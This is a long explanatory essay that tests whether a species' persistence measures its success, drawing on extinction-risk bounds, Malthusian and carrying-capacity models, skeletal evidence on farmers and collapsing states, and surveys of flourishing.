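Two fossil studies suggest the opposite. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, estimating brain size from the space inside the skull. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. The gap fell to 53% when the comparison allowed for differences between orders of mammals, such as carnivores and primates,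 and to 14% when it allowed for the whole family tree, but brain size still helped predict which species survived.

The other study followed Eric Abelson's earlier finding that living mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, reported in Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Abelson then studied 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. According to University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with relatively larger brains were much less likely to die out in a given period, except among the largest tenth of species, where brain size made little difference.

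Abelson suspects that human pressure now overwhelms any advantage a large brain gives. That may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because human hunting is also one of the main suspected causes of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied. Brain size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and weasels don't have general intelligence. Still, if brain size is relevant evidence at all, the long-term record is evidence against Klotz's view.

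### What 300,000 years of survival shows

The age of *Homo sapiens* does show something about natural hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases that spread without modern technology. We can't measure our natural extinction rate directly, because we have not gone extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead ask which rates would make our survival so far very unlikely. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

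e^(−μt)

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The table gives the yearly risks at which the chance of surviving to the present would have been 10% and one in a million.

| Length of survival | Yearly risk giving a 10% chance | Yearly risk giving a one-in-a-million chance |
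|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, cautious date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper bounds, so the actual risk could be much lower. The figure of 1 in 870,000 again treats a lineage as if it were a species. The genus *Homo* survived for 2 million years, but *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out during that time.

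One objection is that nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out early. Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however lucky it had to be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. In their simplest model, the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, and the bounds on extinction risk change by less than a factor of two even if that rate is extremely low. If extinction were very likely each year, most of the few species that survived long enough to do science would have developed it unusually fast, and so would have a short history. Our long history therefore remains evidence of low risk.

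The distortion becomes serious only if science almost inevitably takes about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit other evidence. For example, even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years gives only about one every 30 million years.

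None of this applies to dangers that earlier humans did not face. Our ancestors' survival through 200,000 years of volcanoes is not evidence of how dangerous nuclear weapons are, because those have existed for only about 80 years. If we apply the same formula to those 80 years, a yearly extinction risk as high as 1 in 35 would still have left a 10% chance of surviving until now, so the bound is too weak to be reassuring.

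Estimates of man-made risk therefore involve much more guesswork. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a scenario analysis from 2026, puts the yearly danger to a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but it concerns the survival of civilisations rather than species. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken our ability to respond to other threats.

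Natural and man-made risks can also combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the bound of 1 in 870,000 does not account for how natural hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, air travel can now carry a new disease across the world in a day.

### Whether only intelligence endangers itself

The contrast between natural and man-made risk supports part of Klotz's last claim about biology. Humans have probably become the greatest threat to their own survival through their intelligence. Klotz thinks this is no accident, because the knowledge that lets people cure diseases also lets them design worse ones. He points out that humans took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and then only 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. He infers that a generally intelligent species may predictably acquire the means to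 destroy itself, but humans are only one case, which is very little evidence for a general rule.

It also isn't clear that only intelligent species endanger themselves. Evolutionary suicide and the ecological suicide of soil microbes both happen without intelligence. Klotz says that no other species has created a threat to itself of comparable magnitude. That excludes the deaths of a few laboratory colonies, but cyanobacteria, which come first on his list of long-lived lineages, are harder to rule out.

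Cyanobacteria released the oxygen that began to build up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation. Klotz notes that this oxygen made later, oxygen-breathing life possible, but it was also poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Some geologists have proposed that it also destroyed much of the methane that was keeping the planet warm, helping to cause an ice age severe enough to threaten photosynthetic life itself. Nobody knows how close cyanobacteria came to wiping themselves out. If the proposal is right, a lineage with no intelligence endangered itself on a global scale and then lasted another two billion years.

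Klotz finds a further hint in the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which would make sense if intelligent species usually destroy themselves. He admits that this is speculative. Mayr's argument also offers a competing explanation, because if intelligence hardly ever evolves, there may never have been any other civilisations to detect.

A stronger objection is that intelligence can prevent extinctions as well as cause them. Sagan argued that any long-lived civilisation must learn to track and deflect asteroids. Klotz calls this kind of objection the most compelling one he faces, but replies that no species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them. This reply has some force for the next few centuries, because natural risks are so small that removing them would not make up for even a modest increase in man-made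 ones.

Over the periods that Klotz prefers, however, natural risks matter a great deal. To have an even chance of lasting 450 million years, a single species would need a yearly extinction risk below about 1 in 650 million. At the impact rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list, it would also have to survive about 75 collisions with asteroids at least 5 kilometres across. A species that could detect and deflect asteroids, which horseshoe crabs cannot do, might have a chance of lasting that long if it did not destroy itself first.

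Klotz also concedes that culture could change the odds, since people can pass on what they learn about avoiding catastrophe, though they can pass on dangerous technology too. He draws conclusions about artificial general intelligence (machines that could solve problems as flexibly as people do) from the idea that intelligence is inherently dangerous to its possessor. He thinks that even a system with goals compatible with ours would carry this danger, that its developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, and that anyone who creates a conscious one owes it the conditions for a good life.

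### Whether a neutral measure is a measure of value

The remaining claim is that persistence is a fair standard. Klotz worries that people judge species by technology and culture because those are what people are good at. He suggests that a reasoning cheetah might rank species by speed. By contrast, we can measure how long any species lasts, and a species has to survive before it can do anything else.

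Duration is only one of the measures we can apply to every organism. Klotz lists others, including biomass, geographic range and the number of species in a group. Plants come first by biomass, and there are about 200 times as many insect species as mammal species. None of these measures is designed to favour intelligence, and they rank different organisms first, so we need some other reason to prefer duration.

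A measure can be neutral between organisms and still have nothing to do with what is worth wanting. Some zircon crystals are more than 4 billion years old. If lasting were valuable in itself, they would be among the most successful things on Earth. Most people would reply that only living things count, which seems reasonable but is a judgment about the value of life.

Survival has instrumental value because everything else depends on it, but it does not follow that more years are always better. A hospital has to keep patients alive to help them, but few people would prefer ten years in a permanent coma to five years of ordinary life.

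Judging species by how well their members' lives go is not biased. We can ask whether life is going well for a whale, an octopus or a person. If bacteria feel nothing and want nothing, then on hedonist and desire theories nothing goes well or badly for them. That result follows from a fact about bacteria, so the standard can give it and still be fair to them.

Klotz separates survival value from usefulness and from intrinsic value, and he denies that we can infer what is good directly from evolutionary success. He also concedes that the richness of a species' experience, including its capacity for understanding, creativity and moral reasoning, may matter however long the species lasts, and he calls this a genuine tension in his argument. He replies that we still have to ask whether these goods outweigh the risk of extinction that comes with intelligence. But losing those goods, and the lives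 that contain them, is a large part of what would make human extinction bad, so someone who gave them no weight would have much less reason to worry about the risk.

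## Growing numbers, lasting states and the quality of lives

Population size is another possible measure of success, and by that measure chickens are very successful. According to recent figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), the world has roughly 27 billion chickens, more than three for every person, and about 1.5 billion cattle. The chicken's wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, survives in far smaller numbers in the forests of South and Southeast Asia. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

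In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses chickens and cattle to distinguish evolutionary success from welfare. There are 27 billion chickens alive at any time and farmers slaughter more than 70 billion a year, so the average chicken lives for less than five months. Those raised for meat usually live for about six weeks. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported on 51,000 British meat chickens at about 40 days old. About 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk, largely because breeders have selected birds that grow very fast.

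Harari measures "evolutionary success" by numbers, which is not the same as fitness, but fitness also conflicts with welfare in farmed chickens. Breeders choose fast-growing birds, which therefore leave more descendants than slow-growing ones, but the fast growth damages their legs. Whether the rise in numbers is good in itself depends partly on how bad these lives are. Each extra bird adds to total well-being if its life is slightly better than nothing, even if it lowers the average, but reduces the total if its life is worse than nothing.

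Chickens do not control their own breeding, so we may learn little about people from them. But Harari thinks something similar happened to humans when they took up farming, which kept more people alive under worse conditions. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the standard explanation of how this could happen.

### The Malthusian model

Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population tends to outgrow its food supply. The modern version of his model assumes that land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. It also assumes that births rise and deaths fall when people have more to eat.

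Imagine a valley of 10,000 people who each eat one ration of food. At that level, 40 people per thousand are born each year and 40 die, so the population stays the same. Each additional tenth of a ration raises births by 1 per thousand and lowers deaths by 1 per thousand. The ration depends on technology, A, and the number of people, N:

ration = A / √N

At first A is 100, which gives a ration of 1. Then someone invents a better plough, which raises A to 120.

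| Time since the new plough | People | Ration |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Just after | 10,000 | 1.20 |
| 50 years | 11,600 | 1.11 |
| 100 years | 12,700 | 1.07 |
| 200 years | 13,800 | 1.02 |
| Eventually | 14,400 | 1.00 |

At first everyone eats 20% more. Births then exceed deaths, the population grows, and the ration shrinks until births and deaths are equal again. This end state is the Malthusian equilibrium. The valley now has 44% more people, each eating as much as people did before the plough. Judged by population size, the plough was a great success, but it did not raise the living standard in the long run.

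In this model, only a change in births or deaths can raise the ration permanently. Suppose a new disease adds 2 deaths per thousand at every level of food in a valley that uses the old plough. The population falls to about 8,300 and the ration settles at 1.1. A custom of marrying later, which removes 2 births per thousand, leads to the same population and ration, but people live longer. In a population of constant size, life expectancy at birth is 1,000 divided by the yearly births per thousand, which gives 25.6 years in the valley with late marriages and 24.4 years in the valley with the disease. The valley with the disease loses more of its children, even though people in both valleys eat equally well.

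### Historians' objections

People often use Malthus's model to argue that institutions made no difference to living standards before industrialization, since any improvement would end in a larger, equally poor population. The historian Bret Devereaux objects to this in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises if the process runs long enough. But Malthus wrote when Britain's population had begun to grow unusually fast, and he took that growth to be normal.

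Earlier farming populations grew slowly, so a society could take centuries to use up the gain from an improvement. In the imaginary valley, a third of the gain from the plough remains after 100 years. A real valley might have had an invasion, a plague or another invention long before the ration returned to 1. Devereaux points out that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, so it never settled at an equilibrium.

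His other objection is that the model leaves out comforts that have little effect on births and deaths. It treats two families that each have 3,000 calories a day per person as equally well off, even if one has a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct while the other has a mud hut and a distant well. A larger population can also support more potters and metalworkers, and Devereaux notes that late medieval peasants often seem to have owned more than their Roman or early medieval counterparts.

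The second objection seems stronger than the first. By rough estimates, world population rose from about 5 million at the beginning of farming to 1 billion in 1800, or by about 0.045% a year. If the imaginary valley grew at that rate, its people would be eating only about 2% more than the equilibrium ration. We would expect such slow growth over thousands of years if most people lived close to equilibrium most of the time. However, the average combines long periods of faster growth with sudden disasters, so some societies could have lived well for several generations.

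### Early farmers

The beginning of farming, about 12,000 years ago, is the best-known case in which human numbers rose while health apparently got worse. Much of the evidence comes from skeletons. Hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough guide to children's health. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review, reports that height declined in most places where people took up farming. It attributes the decline to food shortages, a narrower diet and the diseases that spread in permanent settlements.

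Height also depends on genes, and farming spread across Europe partly through migration. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from other influences on height. They studied bone measurements and ancient DNA from 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. For each person, they compared the height estimated from the bones with the height predicted from the DNA.

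People of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than expected, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Relative to the Neolithic, height then recovered by 1.95 cm in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm in the Iron Age. When Marciniak and colleagues also allowed for overall genetic ancestry, the Neolithic gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap that large would arise by chance 12% of the time.

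This suggests worse health, but the evidence is not strong. In the study's 2021 preprint, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*, only 24 of the 160 people lived before farming, and the DNA scores explained only about 4% of the variation in height. Genes account for most of the variation in height within many modern populations, so the scores probably missed a lot of genetic variation. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that predicted genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived in Europe, which could explain part of the drop in actual height.

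The timing is also more complicated than a sudden fall. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describe a recovery that took 6,000 years. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* traces changes in body size and diet that continued for thousands of years both before and after the transition.

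### Settled and mobile Agta

If farming made people less healthy, farmers may still have become numerous because they had enough extra children to make up for the additional deaths. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's estimate, based on 200 cemeteries, that the average number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. Ten is about as high as any average demographers have recorded, so the estimate may be too high, but a smaller rise would still have had a large effect.

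Some Agta in the northern Philippines live in mobile camps and mostly forage, while others have settled and grow some of their food. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta. People in more settled camps had more viral and parasitic worm infections, and more of their children died. But settled women had enough additional births that their overall reproductive success was still greater.

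Settled mothers average 7.7 births and mobile mothers 6.6, according to *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025). If 60% of mobile mothers' children and 52% of settled mothers' children reached adulthood, mobile mothers would raise an average of 3.96 children and settled mothers about 4.00. Settling would then raise fitness even though a larger share of children died.

Illness among the settled Agta may have other causes besides settlement. Page, Minter and colleagues (2017), in *Hunter-gatherer health and development policy*, studied 415 Agta and found that health worsened as they settled, even though they gained some access to medicine. The researchers attribute this partly to discrimination and badly designed development programmes, which the first farmers did not face. Abigail Page, who led these studies, warns in Popular Archaeology's *Farmers have less leisure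 time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* against assuming that prehistoric people resembled living foragers.

The link between farming and births is not universal either. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, compared 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Societies that anthropologists classify as farmers did not have higher fertility than the others, but individual women who did more farming tended to have more children. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a woman's work spent on farming was associated with about a third of a child more. This association did not hold in every society, and women more involved in paid work and markets had fewer children.

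### The osteological paradox

In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues described a further problem with reading health from skeletons, which they called the osteological paradox. Most bone lesions take time to form, so someone who dies quickly from an infection leaves a skeleton without them, while someone strong enough to survive it may carry them for life.

Suppose 100 children in each of two villages catch the same disease. In the hungry village, 80 die within weeks and 20 survive with damaged bones. In the well-fed village, 30 die and 70 survive with damaged bones. Centuries later, archaeologists find lesions on 20% of the skeletons from the hungry village and 70% of those from the well-fed one. If they take lesions as a sign of poor health, they will conclude that the well-fed village was sicker.

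People also differ in frailty, meaning how likely they are to die compared with others of the same age. *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of medieval London, explains that some of these differences leave no visible trace, so researchers cannot fully correct for them. The people in a cemetery who died at a given age tend to have been frailer than those who lived past it. Birth rates can also mislead, because a growing population has many young members, so its cemetery contains many young people even if nobody's risk of death has changed.

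*Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* found a confusing pattern in a sample of 268 skeletons from about 1000 to 1540. It used layers of dentine in teeth to identify people who had gone badly hungry as children. These people died younger than their peers among those who died at 30 or older, but lived longer among those who died before 30. One possible explanation for the longer lives is that a severely hungry child had to survive for some time to show the signs at all, so it would be rash to infer that childhood hunger protects young adults.

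The paradox could also affect the evidence on early farmers' height. If more stunted children survived to adulthood among farmers than among hunter-gatherers, average adult height would fall without any decline in health. The Agta evidence avoids this problem because the researchers tested living people. It is therefore clearer evidence that a change in the way of life can both increase reproduction and damage health, though it is less informative about prehistory.

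### Wages and health after the Black Death

If growing populations made people poorer, a sudden loss of population should have made the survivors richer. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of its people within about five years. England's population fell from almost 5 million to about 2.5 million and stayed low for more than 150 years, because the plague kept coming back.

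With fewer workers on the same land, landlords had to compete for labour. By the middle of the 15th century, an English labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had in the early 1300s. Halving the population of the imaginary valley would raise the ration by 41%, so the model correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The real gain may have been smaller than daily wages suggest. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that earlier researchers overestimated how many days a year medieval labourers worked, and therefore how much they earned.

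Health seems to have improved too. In 2014 the anthropologist Sharon DeWitte compared almost 600 skeletons from London cemeteries used before and after the Black Death. Adults in the later group tended to live longer, and more reached old age. Better diets may explain this, but the plague had also killed frail people more often than healthy ones, so the survivors would have been tougher on average even with the same diet.

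The Black Death fits the Malthusian model less well in another respect. In the model, scarcity eventually raises the death rate, but plague also needed trade routes and towns to spread. Devereaux doubts that the plague would have been much less deadly if Europe had had 10% or 15% fewer people. The higher wages went to the survivors, so comparing average incomes before and after the plague leaves out everyone who died.

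### How long states last

People often treat a state's survival over many generations as a sign that it served them well. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how states age using survival analysis, a method from medicine. For each age, they measured what share of the states that had lasted that long then ended. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the data covered 324 pre-modern states.

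A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. An adult's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. Very few people therefore live past 100, while a few states last far longer than the rest. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth from the population could all weaken a state over time, but they did not establish which of these was responsible.

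An earlier study, Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), found instead that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. If the risk were always 0.5% a year, for example, an empire would have a 39% chance of ending within the next century whether it was 20 or 200 years old. But Arbesman had only about 40 empires, and *The Mortality of States (MOROS)*, a chapter on the database behind the newer study, notes that his data stop at 600 CE. According to Resilience, Scheffer and colleagues found a pattern similar to their own in a second database, with 291 political units. The evidence now favours a risk that rises with age, at least at first.

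The levelling off is harder to interpret because some states may be more fragile than others. If the weak ones fall first, the old ones will be unusually strong, and the average risk may stop rising even if each state is still becoming more fragile. Missing records could also make the risk at young ages look lower than it was, since a state that lasted only ten years is less likely to have left any.

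These results concern states, although Resource's headline, *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), applies them to civilisations. A region's population, language and religion can continue under a new ruler. At the time of the study, the database did not yet distinguish between kinds of ending, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge planned to record whether each was a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty.

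The lifespan of a state is poor evidence of how people lived in it. The end of a state can mean very different things for the people living through it. When a general took the throne of the Northern Zhou, a Chinese dynasty, from a child emperor in 581, most farmers would have noticed little. The fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 came with famine and wars that killed millions. A state can also last for centuries at the expense of most of its inhabitants. Sparta's institutions were famously stable, but they rested on the forced labour of the helots, who greatly outnumbered the citizens.

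### When states collapse

Some writers argue that the collapse of a state often made ordinary people better off. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott describes the earliest states as systems for taxing grain. Grain ripens all at once above the ground, so a tax collector can see it, measure it and carry it away. Scott argues that many subjects were slaves or forced labourers, and that city walls may have kept people in as well as enemies out. When such a state fell, its people could scatter, grow other crops and avoid both taxes and the diseases of crowded towns. A period that historians call a dark age may therefore have been worse mainly for the rulers, though it also left archaeologists fewer monuments and documents to study.

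Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the study of ageing states, makes a broader version of the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and thinks they arise where rulers can seize stored food, control weapons and stop people from leaving. Inequality then makes them fragile. Kemp argues that many people were healthier and freer after a Goliath fell, and uses the western Roman Empire as an example.

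Bones provide some evidence for this. In 2005 Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten published a study of more than 9,000 height estimates from Europe over two thousand years. Heights stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the 5th and 6th centuries, when its western half collapsed. But migration also changed Europe's population in those centuries, and the osteological paradox applies to these skeletons as it does to those of the first farmers.

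Other evidence shows ordinary people becoming poorer. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins, which even poor households had used under the empire, became rare in much of the west. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel. Cattle also became smaller. The Malthusian model leaves out comforts like these, many of which depended on roads, markets and peace that the state had helped to maintain.

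Deaths are harder to count, since the victims of massacre and famine often have no grave that archaeologists can find. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates that a 20-year-old could expect to live around 20 more years throughout the Byzantine centuries, but only 12.65 more in the period that followed the Ottoman conquest of 1430. Estimates from cemeteries are uncertain because migration and changes in the birth rate can also alter the ages of the dead. Modern records are far better, and they show that the life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet Union broke up.

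Whether a collapse helps people seems to depend on what they lose and where they can go. A farmer who paid heavy taxes to an early state, knew how to forage and lived near open country might well have gained from its collapse. A Roman townsman who bought his bread would probably have gone hungry. Most people today also buy their food, and Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be far worse than the ancient ones, because few people could feed themselves and weapons are much more destructive.

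### Rising numbers and better lives since 1800

The last two centuries are the main exception to the rule that more people means less for each. World population has grown from about 1 billion in 1800 to more than 8 billion today. Over the same period, life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years to about 73, and the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from more than four in ten to fewer than one in twenty. Income per person has risen more than tenfold after adjusting for prices.

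This could not have happened under Malthus's assumptions. Technology improved continuously and much faster than the population grew, whereas the valley got only one new plough. Births also fell as people became richer, but in the model they rise. New farming methods and energy sources raised the carrying capacity, the number of people the land could support indefinitely.

Better technology and medicine caused both the growth in population and the improvement in lives, so the fact that they rose together does not show that large populations make lives go well, although a larger population may produce more inventors. The gains were also uneven. In Britain's industrial cities, crowding and dirty water kept life expectancy very low for much of the 19th century, and colonial rule exposed many people elsewhere to famine and forced labour. The same period brought nuclear weapons and most of the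 growth in the world's chicken population, which is now 27 billion. Still, the period shows that population and well-being do not have to move in opposite directions.

### Measuring flourishing directly

Income, height and lifespan are indirect signs of flourishing, but researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard University and Byron Johnson of Baylor University, published its first main results in 2025. The polling company Gallup surveyed about 200,000 adults in 22 countries and territories, and the researchers plan to question the same people again over several years.

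The survey's main index has six parts: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security. Respondents answer two questions on each part, scored from 0 to 10, and the index is the average. Indonesia came first and Japan last, although Japan is much richer and its people live more than ten years longer. Many wealthy countries did well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships. In several countries, young adults reported lower flourishing than older ones.

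The index resembles an objective-list theory of well-being, because it counts character and relationships separately from happiness. Hedonists would object to giving virtue the same weight as happiness, and someone who cares most about knowledge or achievement would object that the list leaves these out. Survey answers are also hard to compare between countries. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the extremes of a scale, so part of the gap between Japan and Indonesia may reflect how people use the scale. People used to hardship may also report being satisfied with very little.

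Another problem is that surveys include only the living, so a child who dies at age two never lowers a country's score. Suppose people in one country rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and live for 80 years on average, while people in another rate theirs at 8 and live for 60. The second country has the higher average score, but if we multiply each score by the average lifespan, the first comes out ahead, by 560 to 480.

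## How culture supports more people than the land would

The world now has more than a thousand times as many people as it had when farming began. The amount of land has hardly changed, and people's bodies have changed much less than their know-how. Some writers conclude that culture holds humanity far from equilibrium, the state it would settle into if some supporting process stopped. They might mean any of at least three equilibria, and a population can be far from one while close to another.

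### Three equilibria

Thermodynamic equilibrium is a state in which no differences in temperature, pressure or chemistry remain to drive any process. A candle flame stays out of equilibrium by burning wax, and a cell does so by using food. William Rees, a human ecologist at the University of British Columbia, writes in The Overpopulation Project's *What you should know but didn't know to ask about overshoot* that each of his readers is a "dissipative structure", meaning something that keeps its form by taking in energy and giving off heat and waste. He thinks the whole human economy is one too. This is true, but every other living thing, such as a horseshoe crab, is also a dissipative structure and stays far from equilibrium until it dies.

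Ecological equilibrium is the population size at which limits on food, space and other resources bring births and deaths into balance. That size depends on technology. If everyone forgot how to farm, the population would fall to what foraging could support, so humanity is now very far above the equilibrium for foragers. It may be below, near or above the equilibrium for people with modern technology.

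Genetic equilibrium is the state in which natural selection has shaped behaviour to maximise reproduction in the present environment. The use of contraception suggests that people are far from this state too, but that is a separate question from how many people the land can feed.

### How culture raises carrying capacity

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't know how to prepare it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the ways the Yandruwandha prepared it seem to have made it safe. Without that knowledge, the same creek could support far fewer people.

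Knowledge like this usually builds up over many generations, as each learns what the last one knew and adds a little. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that this accumulation was crucial to the rapid spread of humans across the world, because it produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution can produce useful changes to the body. Fire, farming and industry also gave people access to more energy. Lenton and Weisz compare these steps to the origin of photosynthesis, which increased the energy available to life as a whole.

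Nitrogen fertiliser shows how large the effect can be. Plants need nitrogen, but most cannot use the gas in the air. Farmers once relied on manure and crops such as beans, whose roots house bacteria that convert the gas into a form plants can use. In the early 20th century, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed an industrial way to convert it. Richerson and Boyd, in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, cite a 1997 estimate that industry converted about 80 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, while natural processes on land converted 90 to 140 million. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic fertiliser was feeding about 48% of the world's people.

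### The logistic equation

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the standard model of growth towards a limit in 1838. If N is the size of a population, its rate of growth is

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate when resources are plentiful and K is the carrying capacity. A very small population grows at nearly the full rate r, and growth stops when N reaches K.

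Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, use this equation to show how quickly people can fill new space. If r is 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of carrying capacity reaches 99% in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the capacity, the population fills the extra space in about 459 years. So over thousands of years, inventions mostly increase the population, as in the Malthusian model.

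The equation treats K as fixed, so it is a poor guide when technology is changing. Verhulst later tried a revised formula that, according to Nautilus, put the limit for Belgium at 9.4 million people, but more than 11 million live there now.

### When each person adds to the capacity

In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen proposed a model in which the capacity changes as the population does. He used two equations:

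dP/dt = r × P × (K − P)

dK/dt = c × dP/dt

P is the population, and K − P is how many more people the land could support. Each additional person fills one of these places but also creates c new ones, for example by digging an irrigation ditch. Cohen named c after the 18th-century Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that human ingenuity would keep solving the problems of population growth.

Suppose a village has 100 people, its land can support 110, and its population is at first growing by 1% a year. The model gives these populations for different values of c:

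| Places each new person creates | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years | 90 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 124 | 146 | 164 | 172 | 200 |
| 1 | 128 | 165 | 212 | 246 | Grows forever at 1% a year |
| 1.1 | 133 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | Infinite by year 100 |

When each person creates exactly one place, the number of spare places stays at 10 and growth stays at 1%. When each creates fewer, the spare places run out and growth stops, though at 0.9 the village doubles before that happens. When each creates more, the spare places multiply and growth speeds up. No real population can become infinite, so c can't stay above 1 forever, but it may have done so for a long time. *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, Miller's teaching worksheet on the model, gives Cohen's figures for world population growth: 0.04% a year between AD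 1 and 1650, rising to a peak of 2.1% in the late 1960s.

To allow for the slowdown since then, Cohen let c shrink as the population P grows, reasoning that each person has a smaller share of resources to work with. He set c equal to L/P, where L is 3.7 billion in his illustration. Each person then creates more than one place when the population is below L, and less than one when it is above. Growth in the model is fastest when the population equals L, and the real population passed 3.7 billion around 1970. This timing is not independent evidence for the model, because Cohen chose L to fit the historical record.

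With the starting values in Miller's worksheet, the model's population levels off at about 15.5 billion. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the real population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. One reason for the difference is that population growth in Cohen's model slows only because places run short. DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, suggests that real growth is more likely to slow because higher incomes change how many children people have.

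Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, points out that people in Cohen's model can never lose carrying capacity once they have gained it. Stutz adds losses from consumption that rise faster than the population, to represent depleted resources and conflicts over land and water. If those losses are large enough, an extra person lowers the capacity. A population can keep growing for some time after its capacity starts to fall, so growth on its own is weak evidence that the capacity is secure.

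### Why capacity might keep growing

An extra farmer can work only one field, but anyone can use a better plough once somebody has invented it. Larger populations have more potential inventors and, according to Richerson and colleagues, are less likely to lose skills by chance. More people can therefore produce more technology, which supports still more people.

Richerson and colleagues also model innovation as a response to hardship. Suppose a person needs an income of 1 to subsist, and people look for better methods whenever income falls below 2. Income settles at about 1.09 if they innovate slowly and 1.5 if they innovate ten times faster. In either case the population keeps growing, at a rate that depends on the speed of innovation. Richerson and colleagues think most of the past 10,000 years broadly fits this pattern, until the lasting rise in incomes that began in England after about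 1830.

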